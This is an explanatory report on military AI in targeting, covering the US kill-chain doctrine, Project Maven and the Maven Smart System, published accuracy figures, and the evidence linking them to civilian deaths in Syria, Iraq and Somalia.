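# Military AI in the Kill Chain: What Is Publicly Known About Software That Identifies Targets

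## What a kill chain is, and how public claims about military AI can be checked

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, attacks it and checks the result. The US military counts six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People did all of this long before computers could recognise objects in images, and much of the work is clerical, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another or looking up lists of protected sites. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the kill chain. Some programs mark vehicles in drone video, and others rank possible targets or suggest a weapon. A person usually then approves or refuses the strike.

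Outsiders find it hard to judge how well such software works because armed forces keep most of the details secret, and the officials, manufacturers, journalists and campaigners who discuss it often use the same word for quite different jobs. The steps of the kill chain are public, however. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual for the US armed forces, sets out what staff need to know at each step.

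### One launcher, six steps

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck with a long tube on its back, parked at the edge of a wood. The Joint Chiefs also use mobile missiles as an example, because staff usually know that the enemy has them but not where they are.

Finding a target means only deciding that something deserves a closer look. Staff need to know the commander's priorities, such as whether launchers justify pulling a drone off other work. They also need a study of the terrain and of where launchers tend to hide, and a plan for which sensors watch which places. Officers call a first detection like the truck an "emerging target". They may pursue it at once, pass it to slower planning, keep watching because they cannot tell what it is, or drop it. If it turns out to be something that forces must not attack, they can add it to the no-strike list.

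At the fix step, staff focus sensors on the truck to confirm what it is and locate it as precisely as the weapon requires. They also estimate how long it will stay there. The main result is "positive identification", which can be based on the truck's appearance, its radar or radio emissions, or a friend-or-foe signal. At the track step, staff keep the truck in view until they know the effect of the strike. If the sensors lose it under the trees, staff will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again, because the truck that comes out could be a different one.

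Most of the decisions come in the step called "target". Operations staff check that attacking the launcher would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may use violence), and that no restriction protects the site. They choose a weapon, clear the area of friendly forces, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and ask someone with authority to approve. The Joint Chiefs warn that this can take a long time. They also forbid staff to decide solely by "a mechanistic or numeric process" when civilians may die.

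During the engage step, a crew must receive and understand the order. Identification continues, since a bus stopping beside the launcher may change the decision. At the assess step, analysts check whether the weapon hit and what damage it did, and after a confirmed miss a commander may authorise another shot. Confirming a hit doesn't confirm that the target was correctly identified, which matters for every claim about accuracy. If analysts see a burning truck, they know the weapon hit a truck, but they are relying on the fix step for the conclusion that it was a launcher unless somebody rechecks the identification too.

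The steps can overlap, and a single armed drone may carry out all of them. The Joint Chiefs describe finding, fixing, tracking and assessing as heavy on surveillance, and targeting and engaging as heavy on labour and decisions. Image-recognition software is most obviously useful in the surveillance steps. *What is the kill chain*, a public explainer from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, similarly says that target recognition speeds up finding and fixing, video analysis helps with tracking, and ranking algorithms help staff choose a weapon. The ministry presents the gain mainly as time saved. It says that coordinating a fire mission by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or more, and that AI can save analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend searching images and video for signs of the enemy. It gives no matching figure for the whole chain.

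### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The US military uses the term dynamic targeting when staff find a launcher during an operation and decide what to do about it within hours or minutes. In deliberate targeting, analysts study a system such as an air-defence network in advance, work out which parts it depends on, and build an electronic folder on each. They submit the folders for checking and put the results on a list from which commanders choose. Some of these targets get a fixed time of attack. Others are "on call", meaning that the plan is ready and the force waits for the target to appear. The launcher would be on call if staff had prepared for it, and "unanticipated" if nobody had expected one there.

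Both kinds of targeting belong to a larger planning cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and moves through target development, the choice of means, approval, execution and assessment. The six steps of the kill chain take place in the execution phase, where staff also use them to confirm targets already on file. The Joint Chiefs want the same rigour in both kinds, but accept that there may be less detail about a target found on the day.

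A live detection can be hasty, and a target file can be out of date. For example, a building may have been a headquarters when the analyst wrote the entry but have since become something else, so before a planned strike staff must check whether the target still matters and whether its location is right. A program that generates entries for the files therefore needs different tests from one that spots trucks in live video, even if a newspaper describes both as "AI that finds targets".

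### From network-centric warfare to CJADC2

In the launcher example, the drone may belong to an army brigade while the only aircraft within reach belongs to the air force. If the two services share no data link, people have to relay the sighting by radio and telephone and retype it. The best-known version of the idea of removing that delay is *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article by Arthur Cebrowski, a US Navy vice admiral, and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Pentagon's Joint Staff. It was the first public account of the idea as a distinct concept, though an earlier US Navy publication had already used the name. Network-centric warfare means fighting with sensors, commanders and weapons joined by shared data, so that one unit can strike what another sees. Its advocates reason that a well-connected force shares more information, which gives units a common picture and lets them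 coordinate among themselves instead of waiting for orders. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century* also includes supply and medical care among the uses of military networks.

T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, replied in the same journal with *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He attacked the prediction that the owner of such a network would dominate the battlefield so completely that enemies could only submit, and the business studies that Cebrowski and Garstka had used as evidence. His objection is especially strong for targeting. A shop tracking its stock does not face deception, but a launcher crew has every reason to use camouflage and decoys, and a network will spread a mistaken sighting as fast as a correct one. The idea was influential nevertheless. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, looking back about ten years after the concept's heyday, describes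 its influence on doctrine and on purchases of ships and army vehicles, and the appeal of its promise to lift the "fog of war".

The Pentagon's present version began in 2019 as Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which officials at first promoted as connecting every sensor to every shooter. In 2022 the Department of Defense published its *Summary of the Joint All Domain Command and Control Strategy*, which set the aim of being able to "sense, make sense, and act" everywhere and with partners. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy* (2022) objected that the eight-page summary set ambitious goals but offered little on how the services would meet them. In 2023 the Pentagon added allies to the plan and renamed it Combined JADC2, or CJADC2.

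In its April 2025 audit *Defense Command and Control*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes CJADC2 as a concept for guiding purchases and upgrades. The auditors found operations centres still relying on "swivel chair" work, in which analysts take data from several systems and type it into another, and no framework for measuring progress. A senior Air Force official told them that people now largely regard the every-sensor-to-every-shooter idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. *CJADC2*, from the Pentagon's own AI office (CDAO), likewise describes it as a series of connected capabilities and not a single system. So a statement that "CJADC2 selected the target" doesn't identify a particular piece of software, and the first thing to ask is which program the speaker means.

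### What "autonomous target identification" can mean

Detecting the truck in the earlier example means noticing that an object is there. Classifying it means naming its type, such as a missile launcher rather than a crane. Identifying it means establishing that this particular launcher is a lawful target, meaning that it belongs to the enemy and is neither a decoy nor a wreck. Nominating it means putting it forward for approval, and the decision to strike commits a weapon. US doctrine spreads identification over several checks, from positive identification at the fix step to the legal review at the target step, so an image alone is rarely enough to identify a target.

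Engineers also separate the tasks. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides the naval kill chain into 28 functions and assesses which AI methods suit each one. It treats recognising a contact, judging its intentions from its movements and from intelligence, and choosing a weapon as separate problems. One of the cases behind the project was Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. The ship's crew detected the aircraft without difficulty but mistook it for a hostile one.

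Even "nominate" can mean two things. In the Joint Chiefs' manual, staff nominate a possible target for further study at the find step, and later nominate targets for the list that goes to the commander. Software said to nominate targets may therefore only flag something for further study, or it may come close to proposing an attack.

| What "autonomous target identification" may mean | What the software does with the launcher | What people still have to do |
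|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks a shape in the video | Work out what it is, and everything after that |
| Classification | Labels the shape "missile launcher" | Establish whose it is and whether it is real |
| Identification | Combines several sources and concludes that it is an enemy launcher | Test the conclusion, then weigh the law and the risk to civilians |
| Nomination | Puts the launcher on a list for approval, perhaps with a weapon | Approve or refuse |
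| Selection and attack | Picks out the launcher and strikes it | Decide when and where to switch the weapon on |

Only the last row describes an autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets without further human action after activation. The other rows describe decision-support systems, which gather information or recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Lawyers and governments disagree about the exact wording of these definitions, which matters for the rules. The same recognition model could be used in either kind of system. The difference lies in what happens after the model produces its label, so a video of software drawing boxes around vehicles cannot show which kind of system it belongs to.

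Ukraine's ministry insists that a human makes the final decision to engage. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a project by critics of military AI, starts from the premise that militaries are "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". Taken literally, the charge fits an autonomous weapon and not a decision-support system. But both sides may be right, because a "human in the loop" is only a person who must approve before force is used, and the phrase doesn't specify how much that person checks. People may accept what a machine proposes without questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias. To settle the dispute in a given case, we would need to know how long approvers take, what they see besides the recommendation, and how often they refuse.

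### Precision, recall and base rate

Claims about accuracy usually don't distinguish recall from precision. Recall is the share of real launchers that the software flags, and poor recall leaves launchers free to fire. Precision is the share of its flags that really are launchers, and poor precision sends analysts, or weapons, after other trucks. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common launchers are among all the things the software scans.

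Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers. If the software flags nine of the ten, its recall is 90 percent. If it also wrongly flags one in every hundred of the other vehicles, it raises about 100 false alarms. Only nine of its 109 alerts are then right, so its precision is about 8 percent. At an enemy missile depot where half the vehicles are launchers, about 99 in 100 alerts from the same software would be right. A claim of "accuracy" alone is less useful than either figure, because a program that never flagged anything would be correct about 99.9 percent of the 10,000 vehicles.

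Ukraine's ministry states that its Avengers software "identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time", drawing on more than 100,000 video streams a month. That sounds like recall. To calculate it, somebody must have counted the equipment that the software missed, and the ministry does not explain who did so or how. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot work out the software's precision, meaning how often its alerts are right. "Identifies" may well mean that the software detects and classifies equipment, which is then assumed to be the enemy's because of where the drone was flying. The figure may still be true, and a tool that catches most vehicles in that much video could be very useful to tired analysts.

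### Four kinds of evidence

Four labels help track how a claim about this software is known: on the record, documented, reported and inferred. They apply to individual claims rather than whole publications. Breaking Defense's statement that the 2022 strategy summary ran to eight pages was documented, since anyone could open the summary and count. A claim on the same subject that an article attributed to an anonymous colonel would be labeled reported.

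A claim is on the record when a named official makes it. Cebrowski later directed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, and in his signed foreword to its report *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* he called recent progress "most encouraging" and pointed to Afghanistan and Iraq. Readers know who vouches for that assessment, and that he had co-written the idea's founding article and ran the office promoting it. Officials can be held to their words, which makes lying risky, but they choose what to leave out, and a carefully worded statement can be true but uninformative. "A human makes the final decision" is true whether an officer studies a case for an hour or glances at it. Unsigned pages, such as the Ukrainian ministry's, are weaker evidence because an institution answers for them but no particular person does.

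Documented claims rest on a contract, a court filing or some other released paper. The targeting manual, for example, proves what the Joint Chiefs told US staffs to do in 2018, but not that a given staff did it on a given night, and its preface lets commanders depart from the doctrine in exceptional circumstances. A contract similarly shows that a force bought a program, perhaps for a stated purpose, but not whether any unit used it in a strike. Documents also go out of date. For example, the slogan about every sensor and every shooter in an early briefing describes a goal that officials have since dropped.

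Reported claims come from journalism and books based on interviews. For example, three unnamed officers might tell a newspaper that their unit no longer checks the software's launcher alerts against a second sensor. Contracts and manuals would rarely reveal that, and insiders are often the only source. But readers cannot question the officers, who may have seen only one unit for one month, may hold a grudge, or may have misunderstood the software. Having several sources helps only if they learned of the practice separately. The same caution applies to the Air Force official in the GAO audit, whose name the auditors know but readers do not.

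An inferred claim is a conclusion drawn from indirect signs. Suppose satellite pictures show a launcher intact at noon and burnt out at twenty past, and a commentator concludes that AI must have found it because people could not have worked so fast. According to the Ukrainian ministry, crews working by hand could get from a sighting to opening fire in 15 to 20 minutes, so the inference fails unless something else supports it, such as a log or a witness. When a force says nothing, inference is often all there is, and it can be sound, but the commentator should give readers the signs as well as the conclusion.

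A manufacturer's sales page shows what the company claims, but it is poor evidence that the claims are true. Lockheed Martin's *Combined Joint All-Domain Command & Control*, for example, promises "decision making in seconds vs. minutes" without specifying which decision or who currently takes minutes to make it. Demonstrations are better evidence because the system has to work in front of an audience, but the seller normally picks the terrain, the weather and the objects on show. If a demonstration puts five launchers and two lorries in an open field, targets make up a larger share of the objects than they are likely to on any battlefield, and nobody is trying to hide them. A buyer learns more by having independent testers run the software on footage it has never processed, count the misses and false alarms, and publish both.

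## Project Maven: software that finds vehicles and people in drone video

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense program, begun in 2017, that develops software to find objects such as vehicles and people in surveillance footage. It is the best-known military AI program in the United States, but the Pentagon keeps its budget secret, and journalists have for years been unable to get its records under freedom of information law. Much of what outsiders know comes from one book, *Project Maven* (2026) by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, which draws on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praises the book as neutral but wonders whether people on the project sometimes gave Manson a curated view. Most claims in this section are therefore "reported" ones, and articles that repeat the book's claims do not independently confirm them.

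### More video than analysts

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch. Some filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. There is no precise public figure for the backlog, so for comparison CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

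Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using AI to search the drone video. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and the demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. As Kraus recounts from the book, the demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted software in the field by the end of the year.

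The founding memo covered only the use of AI on drone video. Manson told The Wire China that for several years even internal discussions avoided the word "targeting", although some of the founders said they had always had targeting in mind. So an official who described Maven in those years as a tool for sorting video could have described the software accurately but omitted its purpose.

### From labelled images to boxes on a screen

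To build this kind of software, people first go through thousands of images, draw a box around each object of interest and label it as, for example, a truck, person or building. Engineers then train a model on the labelled images. The model predicts where the objects are, and a program compares the predictions with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineers run the model on video it has not processed before. The model draws boxes on the frames and gives each box a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. An analyst then confirms or rejects each box.

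Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score below which the software doesn't show a box on the screen. With a lower threshold, analysts miss fewer real vehicles but see more false alarms. The same model can therefore have good recall or good precision depending on the threshold, which is one reason a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret. A score of 0.9 should mean that nine out of ten boxes with that score are right, but that holds only if engineers have checked the scores against real results, in conditions like those in which the model will be used.

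CSIS explains that the current Maven software shows possible targets in a yellow box and that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. How carefully they do so varies. One officer, speaking to Manson, described agreeing with the algorithm as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Getting good labels was a problem from the start. The military had years of old drone video, but it was stored in cupboards in formats that the new systems couldn't use. Volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently, and some scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. The quality of commercial labelling varied between firms. Manson says that problems with labelling persist, and that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, says that a single algorithm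 needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images.

Google was an early supplier, but its employees protested when they learned of the work in 2018. The company decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor and built the interface now called the Maven Smart System.

Manson attributes Maven's image-recognition models to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Many people assume that Palantir made them because of its role in the interface, but Manson's account makes it hard to credit or blame Palantir for what the early models did.

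### First use in Somalia, Iraq and Syria

The first software reached military units in December 2017. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, from a magazine about geospatial intelligence, says the team sent an algorithm to the Middle East to analyze video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. *Maven's dawn* (Namir Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, draws on Manson's book to report that Maven arrived that same month in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, where it was used at Baledogle airbase, a post for US special forces. Eight months before publishing this investigation, Airwars had placed Maven's first major deployment in Ukraine in 2022, so the book moved the accepted start of Maven's history back by more than four years.

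After the software was deployed, the special operators in Somalia thought it useless and disconnected it. In Manson's words, it "may as well have been in a closet". *Point, click, destroy* reports that early on, algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. With help from a Maven contractor, the operators later found that the software could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, and during one raid it flagged someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong, Kraus reports.

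By 2018 the military was using Maven at more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, where the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The software improved, and the book describes one case that supporters can fairly cite. US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed, after 40 seconds, that a shepherd had walked into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. That speed is a real advantage when a civilian may be about to die. But this was one replay of a case in which a person was slow, and it doesn't show how many false detections the software would have made over hours of similar video.

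### The published accuracy figures

Most published figures for Maven's accuracy come from Manson's reporting, in the book or at Bloomberg, and they cover different years, landscapes and objects.

| When and where | Figure | First source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017, ScanEagle video, a week into combat trials | About 80% for people, vehicles and types of building | Defense One, relayed by Trajectory |
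| Afghanistan, after early improvements | 70% | Manson's book, relayed by *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Manson, to The Wire China |
| Ukraine, from 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | Manson, to The Wire China |
| US analysts and Maven, published 2024 | About 60% for Maven, 84% for people | Bloomberg |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | Manson's book, relayed by *Point, click, destroy* |

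Critics most often cite the Bloomberg comparison, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relays. It is useful because it includes a human score. Manson says the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline, so nobody could say whether the software was better or worse than the analysts it was supposed to help. But "60 percent accurate" could refer to either recall or precision. The figure is also from 2024, so it can't show how well the software works now.

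Bloomberg's figure for snow was even lower. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) cites US officials who spoke to Bloomberg, but attributes a score below 30 percent to desert terrain, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly, and lists snow separately as a hindrance. The two versions may rest on the same few remarks. Either way, the table shows that models do badly in places unlike those they were trained on. Algorithms that worked against dusty yellow ground failed against green jungle. In Ukraine, they couldn't recognise tanks in snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for checking the result of a strike.

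Air Force testers saw the same weakness in an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021, Defense One reported. The model had learned to find a single missile from an oblique angle. When the testers switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the model was right only about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was about 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data. For an analyst, this is worse than low accuracy alone, because the displayed confidence gives no warning of the errors and a confidence threshold doesn't filter them out.

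Retraining on new data can restore much of the lost performance. In Ukraine, the team collected satellite images of Russian tanks on the route to Kyiv and had the companies retrain their algorithms, and scores began to recover. Manson points out that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

There are few newer accuracy percentages. Since 2023 the US military has collected images of Chinese ships, and it recently showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But Manson has learned of many problems at sea, where spray can block the view of a boat with only one camera, and she says that accuracy remains below what anyone would want. The most informative recent figure may be the rate of false detections in Ukraine, ten per square kilometre. At that rate, the software would produce 1,000 false alerts in a sector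 of 100 square kilometres. If the sector also contained 100 real vehicles and the software found them all, only about 9 percent of its alerts would be right. Analysts could still find that useful if they would otherwise have to search the whole sector by eye, but only if they had time to discard the false alerts.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Manson's book first made Maven's part in the operation public. According to Shabibi, most US surveillance was pointed at the compound when Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

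A farm labourer named Barakat later told NPR, the US public radio network, that he was on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends, about 300 metres from the raid, when helicopters fired on them. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

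The detection is a claim reported in the book, and the account of the victims is a claim reported by NPR. Shabibi connects the two, and without the second review nobody outside the Pentagon can check that connection against military records. *Point, click, destroy* also mentions Maven's use in the raid, but its source is the same book. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, relies only on Shabibi's article. It also lists Palantir as the developer, which is doubtful for the reason given earlier.

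If the accounts are right, the software did what its makers intended and found the vehicle on the road. The failure came in the next step, establishing who was inside, and nothing in Shabibi's account suggests that the software did that or that the commander thought it had. Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes too far for one detection followed by a person's order. But it would be wrong to clear Maven of any part in the deaths, because the three men might well have driven home if the software had missed the vehicle, as the human observers did. Software can help to kill civilians without making a mistake of its own, by showing more things to a commander who has little time to find out what they are.

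### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore said. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, no US official had said this about particular strikes before.

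Moore's statement is much firmer evidence than exists for Barisha because Moore was a named official speaking for the command that carried out the strikes. It is still limited. Software that shows where there "might be threats" works at the find step of the kill chain, and the statement does not specify how many of the 85 targets the software found first or what other evidence analysts had for each.

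Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, died that night when a strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. The US military was slow to acknowledge the harm. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that a civilian-harm report in late 2024 described two civilian deaths as "more likely than not", and that a July 2025 Department of Defense report confirmed the death of one man. Airwars also obtained a letter of condolence to the family, dated 29 January 2025.

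The role of AI in the death is much less clear. A CENTCOM spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators never checked whether AI was used, but then the first would give the family very little information. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they cover whether civilians were harmed, but not the technology behind the choice of target.

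The Airwars headline ends in a question mark, and retellings of the story should keep that uncertainty. Al-Rawi died on a night of strikes for which a US official said Maven had helped find targets, but the evidence doesn't show that Maven found this one. Even if it did, the car may have been what the military meant to hit, in which case the error was in the check for civilians nearby. That check is part of the target step, and Moore never claimed that Maven performed it.

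### Somalia before and after Maven

Evidence about individual cases depends on what the military discloses, so Shabibi tried a statistical approach. The investigation, which The Intercept also published on 18 November 2026, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The counts come from Airwars, which built its dataset from statements by US Africa Command (AFRICOM), local and international news, photos, videos, social media and internal military documents that journalists had obtained (The Intercept, 2020).

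Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives the figures in the first three rows below. The last row follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
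| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate, but most of the rise comes from an increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. The estimate of that higher toll is based on few cases. About nine of the 64 strikes in the first period, or one in seven, harmed civilians, and only four more would have raised that rate to one in five.

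Shabibi notes that an increase in strikes would fit Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but looser rules could also explain the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Shabibi names all of these as contributing factors. The Intercept (2025) had earlier linked a tripling of attacks in Somalia to the relaxed rules, and The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* counts 219 US attacks there in Trump's first term, compared with 48 in Obama's eight years. Because the rules changed before the software arrived, some strikes under the new rules fall in the "before"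 period, which makes the before-and-after comparison even harder to interpret.

If the special operators in Somalia unplugged Maven because it was useless, it could not have influenced a strike until some unknown date after they received it in December 2017. The study treats every strike after they received it as part of the Maven period. Maven probably played no part in some of those strikes, and the number in which it did is classified.

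The death counts are also contestable, but the US military's own are hardly more reliable. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering almost 19 years, puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while US forces confirm five. After a strike on 2 August 2018, AFRICOM announced that it had killed four terrorists and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that AFRICOM later dismissed allegations of civilian harm as "non-credible", while Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the strike, including witnesses. Airwars' totals are also hard to reconcile, because the study's two periods add up to at least 104 deaths, while the archived page gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That page includes only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair, so the study may include weaker allegations, or Airwars may have revised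 its ratings since.

Shabibi's conclusion is more modest than the headline. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi concedes that establishing its role in civilian harm across a large enough sample is "nigh impossible", and argues only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems a fair reply to Maven's advocates, some of whom make strong claims on weak grounds. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 without any help from Maven, one member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the project had not been delayed, which is a guess. Asked about the Somalia findings, Palantir answered that its technology is critical to the "protection of civilians in the case of war", but it offered no figures, and its interface came after the 2017 deployment.

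A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same country and under the same rules. Researchers would need a record of which strikes used Maven. The military hasn't published one, and if CENTCOM really has "no way of knowing" in the case of al-Rawi, it may not have kept one.

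## Maven Smart System: from a detected object to a proposed strike

Project Maven's image-recognition models only produce labels. Before a strike on a labelled truck, someone has to put it on a map, compare it with other intelligence, choose a weapon and give an order. US forces now do much of that work in the Maven Smart System (MSS), a Palantir software platform. People call both "Maven", but Project Maven is the Pentagon program that began in 2017, and MSS is one of its products.

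CSIS describes the Maven Smart System (MSS) as a platform that takes in many data feeds, including detections from Maven's recognition models. An officer working in MSS may choose a target that a model spotted in drone video, or one that came from a radar or an intercepted call. So when an official says that a headquarters "used Maven" for a strike, the official may mean that software found the target, or only that somebody looked at it on Palantir's map. At a headquarters that does all its targeting in MSS, the second meaning would be true of every strike.

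From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System licences and managed the functions that handle text. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the CDAO to take over all oversight of the system.

### From a yellow box to an order

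CSIS describes what a user does in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of MSS. A recognition model finds a possible target in a live satellite or drone feed and draws a yellow box around it. When the user selects the target, the software shows which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and a recommendation algorithm can propose and rank them. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike from the same interface, and then watches surveillance feeds to see what happened. Manson describes the process similarly in Wiener Zeitung's *Wie künstliche Intelligenz Kriege verändert*, saying that a user can choose both the target and the weapon with a click.

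| Stage | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Draws a box around an object and labels it | Confirms or rejects the label |
| Selection | Shows the object alongside other data on the map | Chooses it as a target |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes and ranks the available options | Compares them and picks one |
| Order | Provides the means of sending the order | Gives the order |
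| Effects | Displays surveillance feeds | Watches and judges the result |

In the demonstration, a person acts at every stage, so MSS is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. But the software determines which objects in the video and which weapons on the list the person sees first.

Suppose staff expect a missile launcher to drive off in 15 minutes. An armed drone can strike in four minutes but must then turn back for fuel, while a jet can strike in nine minutes and stay for an hour. If the algorithm gives the most weight to time, it ranks the drone first. An officer who wants to watch the site afterwards, or to have a second shot in reserve, would prefer the jet. If the launcher is parked beside a house, warhead size matters more than time or fuel. CSIS gives time, distance and fuel as examples of the factors used, so the full list is probably longer. CSIS does not report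 how the algorithm weighs them, and an officer in a hurry may well take the first option without asking.

Several checks in the US targeting manual, such as the legal review and the estimate of harm to civilians, don't appear in the sequence CSIS describes. Staff may do them away from the screen or in a part of the software that the demonstration leaves out. A viewer can't tell whether a click on "select" records the result of a long check or takes the place of one.

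CSIS reports that MSS also brings information about civilian populations into the same interface. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Palantir's tools for the civilian-harm check. These are optional AI tools in Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses, and they scan documents for signs that civilians or civilian buildings are at risk. Palantir demonstrated them in June 2025. They could be valuable, because useful information often sits in reports that nobody has time to read during a targeting cycle. But they can find only civilians whom somebody has already written about, so a search that finds nothing may mean that the building is empty or that no report mentions the family inside.

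The clearest benefit of MSS is that people no longer have to copy data from one system to another. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". In September the figure was "six, eight, ten", as summarised in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). GAO's auditors, who had no reason to promote Palantir, also found people retyping data between systems in US operations centres.

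### 179 data sources on one map

MSS combines data from many systems into a single picture, a process called data fusion. The MSS installation at CENTCOM drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson, whose figure CSIS cites. Unnamed people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Targeting decisions can use sources such as drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many of the systems that produce this data have their own formats, and before MSS an analyst might have had to compare printouts from terminals in different places.

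Besides putting reports on one map, fusion requires the software or an analyst to decide which of them describe the same object. Suppose a radar records a moving vehicle at 10:02, a drone films a truck two kilometres away at 10:05, and an intercepted radio call at 10:06 mentions a launcher. If all three reports concern one vehicle, together they make a much stronger case for a strike than any of them could alone. If the radar followed a bus and the radio call was about a launcher in another valley, merging the reports creates a false target that appears to be well documented. Users may also see two sources agreeing where there is only one, because two databases have taken an entry from the same old report.

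The figure of 179 therefore describes the breadth of the platform, not how many sources support any particular target. A strike could still be based on a single video feed.

Connecting the sources is hard, often for reasons that are not technical. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined two military processes outside targeting. One was the resupply of ammunition to Army artillery and rocket units, and the other was the joint air tasking cycle, in which staff plan each day's flights on a timeline that has stood at 72 hours for decades. The paper concluded that decision-support software could do the work faster and with fewer people in both cases, and that the main obstacle was getting the data. Much of it exists only inside individual units, in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that no other unit uses.

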